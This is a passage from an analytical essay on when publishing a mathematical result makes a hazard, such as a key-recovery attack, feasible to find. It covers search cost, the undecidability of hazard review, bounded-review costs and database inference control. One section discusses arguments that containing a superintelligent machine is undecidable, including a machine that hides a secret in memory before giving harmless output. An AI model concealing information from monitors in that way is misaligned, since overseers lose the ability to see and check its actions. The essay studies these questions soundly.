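Here ‖X‖ is the number of symbols in the shortest proof of X, |h| is the length of the statement h itself, and the facts in D count as extra axioms. The bound holds because one can write out the proof of T, then the proof of "if T then h", and conclude h. Similarly, anyone with a proof that cites T can replace the citation by putting T's proof at the front, which adds at most the length of T's proof. If T's proof takes 200 pages and the rest takes 10, the combined proof takes 210.

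One copy is enough because any number of later steps in an ordinary proof can use the same earlier line. Logicians also study tree-shaped proofs, in which each line can serve as a premise only once, so the writer has to repeat T's proof at every use. Other systems lack the cut rule, a close relative of the step from T and "if T then h" to h, and Pudlak explains that some proofs in those systems grow beyond any fixed number of repeated exponentials. Mathematicians don't work under either restriction, so the pasting argument holds for the proofs they publish.

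The search can still shrink enormously, as a toy model shows. Suppose the derivation of h has 80 steps, the searcher has two options at each step, and only one sequence of choices leads to h. T is the line this sequence reaches after 35 steps. A searcher who starts from the axioms may have to try 2⁸⁰ sequences, while one who starts from T has 45 steps left and at most 2⁴⁵ sequences to try. The derivation gets shorter by less than half, but the search shrinks by a factor of 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. That is how many lines the searcher could reach in 35 steps from the axioms, and until T is published, the searcher has no way to tell that it is the one to continue from.

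In this model, a searcher who knows T's statement gains almost nothing from its proof. Without the proof, the searcher needs at most 2³⁵ steps to find it and then 2⁴⁵ to reach h, which is about 0.1 per cent more in total than with the proof. In practice, an attacker might skip the proof and test the resulting procedure on a key. Announcing a result while withholding its proof may therefore offer little protection.

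Publishing other theorems alongside T can partly hide it. Qiu and colleagues define the derivation depth of a statement as the number of inferences in the longest chain between it and the stored statements. Storing T reduces the depth of h in the model from 80 to 45, and storing more statements never increases it. Further statements can increase the search cost, however, because each irrelevant theorem gives the searcher another wrong place to start. If T appears among 10,000 equally promising results, the search may take about 2⁵⁸ steps. That is too many for the student, but still about four million times fewer than without T.

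### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that some theorems with long proofs in one system of arithmetic have much shorter proofs in a stronger one, which can seem to contradict the pasting argument. Buss, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states the result for a series of systems. Z₀ is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Z₁ also covers sets of whole numbers, Z₂ adds sets of those sets, and so on. For the theorems that a given system can prove, no computable function of the length of the shortest proof in the next system bounds the length of the shortest proof in the original system. Even a tower of exponentials is too small for some theorems. Gödel gave no proof, but Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, credits Parikh, Krajíček and Buss with later ones.

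The stronger system has axioms that the weaker one cannot prove, so a proof that uses them cannot be converted to the weaker system by inserting their proofs. T has a proof from B, so citing T saves at most the length of that proof. Gödel's theorem would be relevant if someone proved a result from a new axiom outside B. Publishing that result could make some proofs vastly shorter. It could also add consequences that B lacked, in which case the first schema would apply as written. The 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis relies only on Lean's standard axioms, so it is not such a case.

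### A factoring method that nobody can use

*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) clearly illustrates the difference between what exists and what somebody can find. It studies problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring is one, because anyone can multiply the proposed factors together. Searching for a proof of limited length is another. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and a small added term.

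As *levins great discoveries* (2011) notes, he did not indicate how to build the algorithm, but the construction is short. *Universal Search* (2003) describes it for factoring:

1. List all possible programs as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
2. Give p₁ half of the computing time, p₂ a quarter, p₃ an eighth, and continue in the same way.
3. Check every number that a program outputs, and stop when one of them is a factor.

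If p₃ alone would find a factor in 1,000 steps, the whole procedure finds it in about 8,000. In general, the procedure takes at most 2ⁱ times as long as the program in position i, no matter how large the number is.

Suppose that factoring is possible in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. Then some program on the list achieves this, so the universal search also runs in polynomial time. So if a polynomial-time factoring method exists, Levin in effect published one in 1973 with his theorem.

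The optimal algorithm threatens nobody, because its constant factor is far too large. Even a more efficient division of time, which gives a program of L bits a share of about 1/2ᴸ, slows a 1,000-bit program (only 125 characters of code) by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That slowdown is as impractical here as it was for the lattice attack. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin recalls that his mentor Andrei Kolmogorov considered the algorithm too abstract and straightforward to publish.

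*Universal Search* also describes a variant by Marcus Hutter that reduces the multiplier to 5. It spends part of its time looking for proofs that a program is correct and finishes within a certain time, and it runs the fastest program it has certified so far. But its running time includes a huge added constant for the proof search, which is a search cost in the sense defined above. Publishing a fast factoring program with its proof would remove the need for that search, even though the program was already on Levin's list.

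The same distinction appears in cryptographers' definitions. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which has 512 bits in the widely used SHA-512. There are more messages than fingerprints, so some two messages must share one, which is called a collision. A program can find a collision immediately by printing a pair that is already written into it. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, observes that an efficient program of this kind always exists, even if nobody can write it down. According to *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling SHA-512 "collision resistant" means that, as far as anyone can tell, no human being knows such a program.

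### What happens when searchers improve

Under the new definition, the danger of a theorem depends on who is searching, and AI is making searchers better. Suppose someone can run at most 2⁴⁰ steps, which takes about 18 minutes on the student's computer. Finding h with T takes 2⁴⁵ steps, so T is harmless when this person is the one searching. If better AI makes searching 32 times as efficient, the search with T takes 2⁴⁰ steps and T becomes dangerous. It stays dangerous until searching is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as efficient as it was originally. The person can then find h without T, so T no longer counts as dangerous.

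By then the world is less safe than before, because the searcher can find h whether or not anyone publishes T. The definition measures only the difference that publication makes, so a verdict of "not dangerous" can mean either that h is still too hard to find even with T or that the searcher can already find it without T.

The gap may also close sooner than this example suggests, because AI need not reduce the work by the same factor in both cases. A system that is good at guessing useful intermediate results would save the most work where nobody has published them.

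The December disclosure gives some evidence of what it costs to find weaknesses without a published method. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, so at least two leading laboratories could afford to do it. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is plausible for a state with comparable models, but a criminal group with far less computing power might still need someone else to publish the method, which gives the companies a reason to withhold it.

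Even a guarded announcement can shorten the search somewhat. Searchers now know that there is something to find and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. In the toy model, a hint that reveals the right choice at one step halves the search.

The threshold in the definition also leaves out partial progress. A theorem that cuts a search from 2¹²⁰ steps to 2⁹⁰ doesn't enable an attack by anyone who can't run 2⁹⁰ steps, but later theorems then have to shorten the search by less to make an attack feasible. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, said there was little reason to keep Anthropic's lattice result secret for so long, since it had no immediate implications for online security. He may well be right about attacks on present systems, but that reason doesn't cover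 how the result might help later attacks.

Two results can even be decisive together when each is useless alone. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes an extreme case with strings of binary digits. One string, x, requires a very long computation to produce, and another, r, is a record of coin tosses. Flipping each digit of x wherever r has a 1 gives a third string, y. Both r and y look random, and neither helps find x without the other, but anyone who has both can recover x almost at once. If two theorems were related in this way, a reviewer who assessed each one without knowing the other would find that neither made the search any easier.

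Finally, nobody can reliably measure how much computation it takes to find h without T. The figure of 2⁸⁰ in the example is an assumption. A reviewer can report how long the best known search takes, but a better search may exist. Pudlak writes that logicians can prove lower bounds on the length of proofs only for artificial statements or in very weak systems. Levin says that nothing has been proven to support the belief that typical numbers are hard to factor. A reviewer may therefore conclude that T made h feasible to find when it was already feasible without T.

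### What remains of "a property of the theorem's consequences"

Given B and D, every theorem of B has the same consequences as every other, so a theorem's danger can't depend simply on what follows from it. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and "2 + 2 = 4" differ only in which of those consequences they make easier to find.

The first schema made danger depend on the mathematics and facts known at the time. The repaired schema also makes it depend on a searcher with a particular method and limited resources. Two reviewers can therefore agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about whether T is dangerous, because one has a student in mind and the other an intelligence agency. Consequences still matter, because a derivation of h must exist before anyone can find it. If one exists, T is dangerous when it reduces the work of finding that derivation to an amount that somebody has the resources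 to do.

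## Why can no procedure decide in general whether a result has a hazardous consequence?

Before asking how hard a derivation of h is to find, a reviewer would like to know whether one exists. No program can determine this for every mathematical statement T, always finishing with "yes" if T and known mathematics together yield h and "no" if they don't. The proof is short, but it doesn't cover the case that matters most to a reviewer, in which T is a theorem of known mathematics.

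### The results of 1936

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that some classes of yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that Turing himself asked a slightly different question, whether a machine would ever print a given symbol. The two questions are equivalent.

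Suppose a program H always solved the halting problem correctly. Someone could then write a program C that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. C runs forever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts if H predicts that it runs forever. When C is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H predicts that C halts, and halts if H predicts that C runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

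Church showed that no algorithm can separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the unprovable ones, under an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. (A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.) J. Barkley Rosser showed in the same year that consistency alone is enough.

In 1953 Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson published the relevant form of the undecidability result, which concerns Robinson arithmetic, a theory with seven simple axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. The theory proves that 2 + 2 = 4, but it is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers. It is still essentially undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell which statements it proves, and adding axioms cannot change this as long as the theory stays consistent.

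A finished run of a program is a finite calculation, and Robinson arithmetic is strong enough to verify every step. So if a machine M halts, any theory that includes Robinson arithmetic proves "M halts". If the theory proves no false statements of this kind, it proves "M halts" only when M does halt, so an algorithm for deciding what the theory proves would also solve the halting problem. A more careful argument covers consistent theories that prove some false statements.

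### From provability to hazard

Let B be background mathematics with the deployment facts D added as axioms. Assume that B is consistent, that a program can list its axioms, and that it contains Robinson arithmetic. As far as anyone knows, the standard axioms of mathematics meet all three conditions. Assume also that B does not prove h.

The claim is that no algorithm decides, for every statement T, whether B ∪ {T} ⊢ h. In the proof, ¬ means "not".

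1. Add to B the assumption that the hazard statement is false. The resulting theory, B ∪ {¬h}, is consistent. If it led to a contradiction, B would prove h, and by assumption it doesn't.
2. B ∪ {¬h} contains Robinson arithmetic. By the 1953 result, no algorithm decides which statements it proves.
3. For any statement A, B ∪ {¬A} ⊢ h exactly when B ∪ {¬h} ⊢ A, because each amounts to B proving "A or h". In the same way, "if it didn't rain, they played" is equivalent to "if they didn't play, it rained".
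4. Suppose that an algorithm decided which statements T yield h. To find out whether B ∪ {¬h} proves A, someone could run the algorithm on T = ¬A and, by step 3, get the right answer. The algorithm would then decide which statements B ∪ {¬h} proves, which step 2 rules out.

This proof works for any statement h that B does not prove, whether or not h is harmful. For example, h could be a statement about chess.

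### What the proof leaves out

The T in this proof can be any statement, true or false. If an AI outputs only theorems of B, the question is decidable for its outputs. Adding a theorem of B to B leaves the closure unchanged, so the answer is "yes" for every such T if B proves h, and "no" for every such T otherwise. A program that always prints the right one of these two answers is therefore correct. Perhaps nobody knows which answer that is, but a question is undecidable only if no correct program exists.

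The gap is even wider for ordinary hazard statements. Take "this procedure recovers every 2,048-bit key of system S in at most 10¹⁸ steps". There are finitely many such keys and each run has a limit, so a computer with enough time could settle the statement by trying every key. B therefore proves the statement if it is true and refutes it if it is false. (Kang and Kim use the same general fact, that Robinson arithmetic proves every true statement that a finite check can confirm.)

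If B does not prove an h of this kind, it proves ¬h, and the statements T that yield h are then exactly those that contradict B. For such an h, the undecidability proof shows only that no algorithm recognizes every statement that contradicts known mathematics. This limit doesn't affect someone who reviews correct theorems.

### Versions that survive

The problem is undecidable again if T comes from a theory stronger than B. Mathematicians sometimes use axioms beyond the usual ones, and a reader might accept a result proved from them without accepting everything else they imply. Suppose the stronger theory, B⁺, proves h while B does not. Then for any statement A, "h or A" is a theorem of B⁺, and adding it to B yields h exactly when adding A does. An algorithm that could decide whether each theorem of B⁺ yields h when added to B could therefore be used to decide the same for every statement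 A, which no algorithm can do.

This version matters little in practice. The hazard statement must be general, such as "this procedure recovers keys of every length n in at most n³ steps", because B already proves every true statement about a single key length. An attacker also has no reason to care which axioms a proof needs, since they can try the procedure without a proof. None of the attacks in the earlier cases required an unusual axiom.

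In another version of the problem, the hazard statement h varies. Engineers keep building new systems, each with its own ways to fail, so a general-purpose checker would need to take both T and h as inputs. When T is a theorem of B, T doesn't affect the answer, and the checker must decide which hazard statements B proves.

A corollary in Kang and Kim shows why no procedure can decide this for a rich enough family of programs. Fix a rule about what counts as a violation, and suppose that at least one program, Q, commits one. For each machine M, let P be the program that simulates M and then, if the simulation halts, behaves like Q. The corollary assumes that the simulation neither causes a violation nor prevents Q's later one. P then commits a violation exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem. If every statement of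 the form "P eventually commits a violation" that B proves is true, no algorithm can decide which such statements B proves.

The version closest to an actual review concerns theorems that deliver a program. Such a theorem states that the program does one job correctly, and the reviewer wants to know what else it can do. Suppose that Q recovers keys of system S, however slowly. For each machine M, write a program p with two functions:

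- Given a list of numbers, p sorts the list.
- Given a public key of S, p runs M and, if M halts, runs Q on the key.

For every choice of M, "p sorts every list correctly" is a theorem of B with a short proof that doesn't mention keys. Yet p recovers keys exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether the program in the theorem recovers keys. Although T is always a theorem, the answer varies from one T to the next because the hazard statement is about the particular program that T describes.

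Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1953. As Fox (2024) states it in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a property of the functions that programs compute is decidable only if every computable function has it or none does. Some computable functions have the property "recovers keys of S" and others lack it, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has this property. Fox stresses that a person or a program may still settle particular cases. For example, a three-line program that adds two numbers clearly doesn't recover keys.

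Rice's theorem is difficult to apply to hazards because a program is a real hazard only if it finishes in time. The theorem covers only properties shared by all programs that compute the same function, even if one takes a second and another takes a century. Fox calls these properties semantic and all others syntactic. He proves that a nontrivial property is syntactic if it limits running time, so Rice's theorem does not apply to "recovers keys within a day". For keys of a fixed length, that property is decidable, because someone could run the program on every key for as many steps as fit into a day.

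A limit that has to hold at every key length can make the question undecidable again. For example, a program could take a key of n digits and run a machine M for n steps, then run for another 2ⁿ steps if M has halted and stop if it hasn't. This program stays within a limit of roughly n³ steps at every key length exactly when M never halts, which no procedure can decide in general. But systems in use have fixed key lengths, so attackers do not need a method that works at every length. ML-KEM, for instance, fixes its parameter n at 256.

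### Confirming a hazard and ruling one out

If h follows from B, D and T, a long enough search will confirm it. A program can list the axioms, so it can also go through all derivations in order of length and check whether each one ends in h. When it finds such a derivation, anyone can verify it. But if h does not follow, the program runs forever, and we cannot tell from its failures so far whether no derivation exists or the search has not reached one yet.

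Classes of questions with this one-sided behaviour are semi-decidable. Logicians call a statement Σ₁ if it has the form "some candidate passes this check", and Π₁ if it has the form "every candidate passes" or "every candidate fails". "A derivation of h exists" is Σ₁ and can be proved by a single derivation, but its negation is Π₁, and no finite list of failed attempts can prove it.

If a class of hazard questions is undecidable, any reliable system of certificates for the absence of a hazard must leave some harmless cases without a certificate. Suppose instead that every harmless case had a certificate that a program could check, and that no hazardous case had one. Someone could then search for a derivation of the hazardous consequence and for a certificate side by side. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the question would be decidable.

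Proofs are still possible in particular cases. Kang and Kim describe the usual way to show that a program never commits a violation, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. Someone can check these conditions by reading the code, and together they cover every input and any number of steps. In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes prove ¬h, for instance by finding a key on which the procedure fails. If B is consistent, it then cannot prove h.

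That last condition is necessary. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that B does not prove h is also a proof that B is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. B therefore can't prove that even one hazard in this sense is absent. That proof has to come from a stronger theory, whose consistency people must also take on trust. This matters little in practice, because few mathematicians doubt that the standard axioms are consistent.

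Better AI does not remove the asymmetry. Kang and Kim consider any system in which one component proposes candidates, another checks them, and the system answers "no" after a limited number of failures. The limit can depend on the question, and the proposer can be any algorithm that always produces a candidate. Every "yes" is correct, but if the class of questions is undecidable, the system wrongly answers "no" to infinitely many of them.

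Their proof is by contradiction. If the system made only finitely many such errors, someone could put the correct answers to those cases in a table and have the system check it first. The system would then answer every question in the class correctly, which is impossible for an undecidable class. Removing the limit on failures doesn't help either. If the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the system finds every "yes" but never finishes when the answer is "no".

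The result holds for a proposer that lists candidates in alphabetical order and for one trained on every proof ever written. The trained one will find more hazards within the same limit, which is valuable, but finding none still doesn't guarantee that none exist. But the theorem gives no error rate, so the infinitely many errors could all concern statements longer than anyone will ever write down.

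### Earlier arguments about machines and aliens

Researchers have used undecidability to argue about danger before, with mixed success. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm humans. The proof assumes that the programming language has an operation that harms people in a finite time. It constructs a program that runs an arbitrary machine and then performs this operation, so the program does harm if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

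From this they conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, since it could run any program. The conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment, in which a controller has to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, a controller could succeed by blocking everything. Similarly, a reviewer who withholds every theorem will never release a dangerous one, so undecidability only becomes an obstacle when the reviewer also has to release all the harmless ones.

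Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, but Fox objects to this argument. They describe the theorem as covering every nontrivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), which is too broad, because a nontrivial property such as having exactly ten states can be decided by counting. Fox argues that containment, too, depends partly on how a machine works. For example, a machine might write a secret into its memory and erase it before producing a harmless output, but someone watching the memory could still read the secret. If Fox is right, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

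Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but his objection doesn't show that containment is decidable, and he suspects it isn't. The objection also doesn't affect the direct argument from the halting problem. Kang and Kim avoid Rice's theorem for a similar reason. They treat a violation as an event during a run rather than a property of the function the program computes.

In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) claims that it is undecidable whether contact with extraterrestrials would benefit or harm humanity. He infers that a ban on sending messages into space can't rest on the need for more research. His proof doesn't support the claim. He describes a machine that halts if some method of analysis reaches a verdict, and observes that predicting whether it halts is a case of the halting problem. This shows that a solution to the halting problem would help answer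 the question about extraterrestrials. To prove undecidability, he would have to show, conversely, that an answer to that question would solve the halting problem.

No such proof is possible, because he asks a single question. One program could print "benefit" and another "harm", and one of them would be right. People don't know which, but new evidence could reduce their uncertainty. Likewise in mathematics, for a particular T and h, the question "does T yield h?" is never undecidable in Church's and Turing's sense, however hard it may be to answer.

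Draeger and Hahndel (2017), in *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security*, apply Rice's theorem to the total risk of running a system over an unlimited future. They restore decidability by looking only a fixed time ahead, but warn that too short a horizon may miss devastating hazards. Similarly, a reviewer can make a hazard statement decidable by adding a deadline, but may then miss hazards that arise after it.

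### Finite batches

In October 2026 OpenAI published a catalogue of mathematical manuscripts. Kang and Kim report that it contained 719 manuscripts as of 9 October, according to OpenAI's description. For any fixed hazard statement, some table of 719 "yes" or "no" entries classifies every manuscript correctly. The same is true of any finite batch, including everything that humans and machines will ever publish. Undecidability applies only to infinite classes, so it doesn't prevent such a table from existing.

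This objection is correct, but it doesn't help anyone fill in the table. Similarly, a program that prints a hash collision exists, but nobody can write it down.

The busy beaver problem shows how hard it can be to complete even a finite table. Among machines with a given number of states that halt when started on a blank tape, a busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks. There are only finitely many machines with five states, so a complete table of which ones halt must exist. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016, about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that the record stands. The six-state record in 2016 was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

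The five-state case also counts in favour of reviewers. Although the halting problem is undecidable, people settled every case in a large batch by inventing new arguments for the difficult ones. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every case, but mathematicians can use different methods for different cases.

### Theories that an algorithm can decide

Some parts of mathematics are decidable. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave an algorithm that decides whether any statement about whole numbers is true, provided it uses addition but not multiplication. One such statement is "every number is even or one more than an even number". Tarski later found an algorithm for the theory of real closed fields, which covers addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers, and therefore most of school geometry.

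Both algorithms remove phrases such as "there is an x" one at a time. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to "b² − 4c is at least zero", which no longer contains x. Once all such phrases are gone, only a calculation remains. If an AI could output only theorems of one of these theories, an algorithm might seem able to review them completely.

However, neither theory can express the mathematics behind RSA, so their decision procedures can't answer questions about it. Presburger's theory can't multiply two unknown numbers, so it can't define a prime. Tarski's has multiplication but can't single out the whole numbers, and without them factoring is trivial (3,233 is 2 × 1,616.5).

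Restricting the AI's output also doesn't restrict what readers can derive from it. Someone who learns a theorem about real numbers can combine it with number theory, a cipher's specification and the speed of a processor. Their derivation of h may use the restricted theory for only one step.

### When harm has no exact definition

All of these proofs treat the hazard as an exact statement, but harm in general may have no exact definition. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harming them, and how likely a harm must be before it matters. If "harmful" can't be defined exactly, the undecidability proof doesn't apply to it. This doesn't help automated review, because a program also needs an exact definition of what to look for.

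Hazards are unusually easy to define formally in cryptography, since "recovers the private key" has a precise meaning. But a formal definition can be too narrow. An attacker may be able to forge a signature without recovering the key, so a reviewer who correctly rules out key recovery could still miss a forgery attack.

A formal statement can also be too broad. Under Fox's definition, a contained machine must not produce outputs that "entail" dangerous information. He considers adding an ideal requirement that no computable function should turn permitted outputs into forbidden ones, but sets it aside as too general to enforce. No machine could meet it, because a program that ignores its input and prints the forbidden text computes such a function. Like the first schema, the requirement leaves out the work needed to find that program.

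### How much undecidability proves

Undecidability means that no tool can accept arbitrary programs, or arbitrary hazard statements, and always report correctly whether there is a danger. More computing power and better AI won't change that. But a tool that sometimes reports "don't know" is possible, and it could still be useful if it cleared many harmless results and never cleared a dangerous one.

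Undecidability is a much weaker argument when applied to a particular theorem and a particular system. The hazard statement then usually concerns keys of a fixed length, machines of a limited size and a deadline, and a finite check would settle it. Kang and Kim concede the same about real computers. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could examine them all, and Turing's theorem strictly does not apply. But 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. For systems in use, the main obstacle to a complete review is therefore the amount of computation it would take.

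## How much would it cost to check only the consequences within reach?

A reviewer can make the question decidable by asking only whether h can be derived from B, D and T in at most n symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a program can check each one and stop with a correct answer. But in a language with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, or roughly two lines of text. How long a bounded review takes therefore depends on how large n has to be and whether anyone knows a faster method than trying every string.

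### Where to set the limit

The reviewer cannot always compute a sufficient n from the length of h, because no computable function of a theorem's length gives a limit that works for every theorem. Suppose f were such a function, so that every theorem of k symbols had a proof of at most f(k) symbols. A program could then decide whether any given statement follows from B. It would count the statement's symbols, compute f(k), check every string up to that length, and return "no" if none of them was a proof. No such program exists, because provability from B is undecidable. So for any computable f, even a tower of exponentials, some theorem of k symbols has no proof of f(k) symbols or fewer.

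A hazard statement about keys of a fixed length has a computable limit, because trying every key would settle it. For 2,048-bit RSA keys, a proof that tries every key would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries, so knowing the limit doesn't help.

Attackers face the same difficulty, and a derivation that none of them can find does no harm. A reviewer could therefore aim to search as far as the best-equipped attacker can. This standard is sensible, but meeting it takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to cover every theorem and every system before publication, while an attacker can devote all their resources to one theorem and one system for years afterward.

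The length of a derivation is also only a rough guide to whether an attacker can find it. A derivation of millions of symbols can be easy to find if nearly all of it is routine calculation, while a much shorter one may depend on a connection that experts overlook for eleven years, as they did with SIKE.

### Gödel's question to von Neumann

In March 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how quickly the best possible machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel thought it quite possible that the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², and that the consequences would then be enormous. Mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions to the machine, choosing n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. A reviewer checking a result for hazards would likewise want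 to search far enough that finding none would justify stopping.

Gödel's question belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate, in this case the proof, that a computer can check quickly. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that some questions in NP, now called NP-complete, are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. Samuel Buss proved in 1995 that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, which deals only with words such as "and", "or" and "not".

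A fast, general method for bounded reviews would also break RSA, because it could be used to factor large numbers. The statement "3,233 has a factor between 2 and 60" has a very short proof, 53 × 61 = 3,233. A reviewer who could quickly test whether such a statement has a short proof could ask whether the factor lies in the lower half of the range, then keep halving the range until only the factor was left. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, about a thousand such questions would be enough to find the smaller prime.

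NP-completeness does not prove that bounded review is slow, because nobody has shown that NP-complete questions lack a fast method (this is the P versus NP problem). NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and typical ones can be much easier. Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve logic puzzles with millions of variables that come from checking computer chips, but they get stuck on some specially constructed puzzles with a few hundred. A search for hazards could resemble either kind. Attacks on a well-studied cipher are more likely to be hard to find, because cryptographers have already tried the easy ones.

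Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that expectations about the hardest cases changed on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the time needed to solve a certain NP-complete puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables, v. If it is false, the time might grow like 2^√v instead. For 10,000 variables, that would mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still about half a million times the yearly budget of the imaginary intelligence agency described earlier.

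### Counting combinations

A real reviewer would start from known results and ask what the new theorem yields in combination with each of them, rather than go through strings of symbols. Suppose there are 250,000 known results, roughly the number of theorems at the end of 2025 in Mathlib, the main mathematics library for the proof checker Lean. Suppose also that each check takes one second.

| Known results combined with T | Number of checks | One processor | A million processors |
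|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 3 days | under a second |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 990 years | 9 hours |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 80 million years | 80 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 5 trillion years | 5 million years |

The attack on SIKE would fall in the last row at best, because it combined Kani's theorem with at least four other ingredients.

The count exaggerates the work because most combinations are irrelevant. A theorem about colouring maps and a theorem about elliptic curves are usually unrelated, and a mathematician can see this without checking. If a filter could reduce the 250,000 results to the 200 that matter for T, there would be about 1.3 million ways to choose three of them. One processor could check those in 15 days, and all the combinations of four in about two years. Working backwards from a list of feared outcomes can shrink the search further.

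But the filter then has to identify relevant results before anyone has found the connection. That is easy when the subject makes the connection obvious. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a result on the closest vector problem, which the company described as related to post-quantum cryptography. Kani's theorem had no such obvious connection, and a filter trained on the papers cryptographers cited between 2011 and 2022 would probably have discarded it.

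In other respects the count underestimates the work. Mathlib covers only part of published mathematics, and it has no entries for the key formats and chip libraries that belong to D. More importantly, a check rarely takes only one second. After picking a set of results, the reviewer still has to search for a proof that they yield h. A theorem may apply to many different numbers or curves, and a derivation may use it several times. If each check took about 60 hours, as the search for the HAWK attack did, even the first row of the table would take one machine about 1,700 years.

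The price of AI-generated mathematics gives another estimate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. On average, each result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which they value, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000. If every check cost that much, combining one new theorem with each of 250,000 known results would cost between $25 million and $250 million. Checking every pair of known results would cost at least $3 trillion. Most checks would need less computing, because the model could reject an irrelevant combination almost at once, but three hours might be too little for the few that deserved serious attention. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or about 9 per cent. These were open problems that had defeated human experts, so its success rate on the consequences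 of a new theorem could be much higher.

### The same problem in databases

Database researchers have studied a precise version of the reviewer's question. The owner of a database publishes some of its tables and hides the rest. Outsiders can read the published tables and know some general rules that connect the published tables to the hidden ones. The owner wants to know whether outsiders can deduce a particular secret.

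*Inference from Visible Information and Background Knowledge* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a medical database that hides its table of appointments but publishes the names of all patients who have an appointment. The list can never prove that a patient called Smith has an appointment with Dr Jones, but it proves that he doesn't if his name is missing.

Now suppose that Smith is on the list, and that the owner also publishes the names of all doctors who have appointments. If Dr Jones is the only doctor named, every patient on the first list, including Smith, must be seeing Dr Jones. Neither list connects a patient with a doctor, and the owner could have published either one alone without revealing that Smith is seeing Dr Jones.

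The difficulty of the owner's question depends on the rules. For very simple rules, a computer can check in polynomial time, measured by the amount of data, whether the published data prove a secret false. Checking whether the data prove it true can take exponential time, even if the rules are simple and never change. Benedikt and colleagues call this their most significant hardness result. It is firmer than NP-completeness, because computer scientists have proved that no problem this hard can be solved in polynomial time.

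The paper also covers a much richer set of rules, the guarded negation fragment of logic. In this fragment, a rule may deny a relationship between several items only if some table entry already contains all of them. Whether the data reveal a secret is still decidable, in at most doubly exponential time, even if the rules and the secret are part of the input. Doubly exponential growth resembles 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which for n = 10 already has 309 digits, though many cases may take far less time. If the rules can be any statements of the form "whenever these entries exist, some further entry exists", the problem is undecidable.

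Owners may also want to know, before they have any data, whether tables of a certain design could ever reveal the secret, whatever their entries. For some classes of rules, Benedikt and colleagues prove that testing the simplest possible set of entries is enough to answer this question. When they enlarge those classes even slightly, the question becomes undecidable. The comparable request in mathematics would be to approve an entire subject in advance, for example by allowing an AI to publish anything it proves about graphs.

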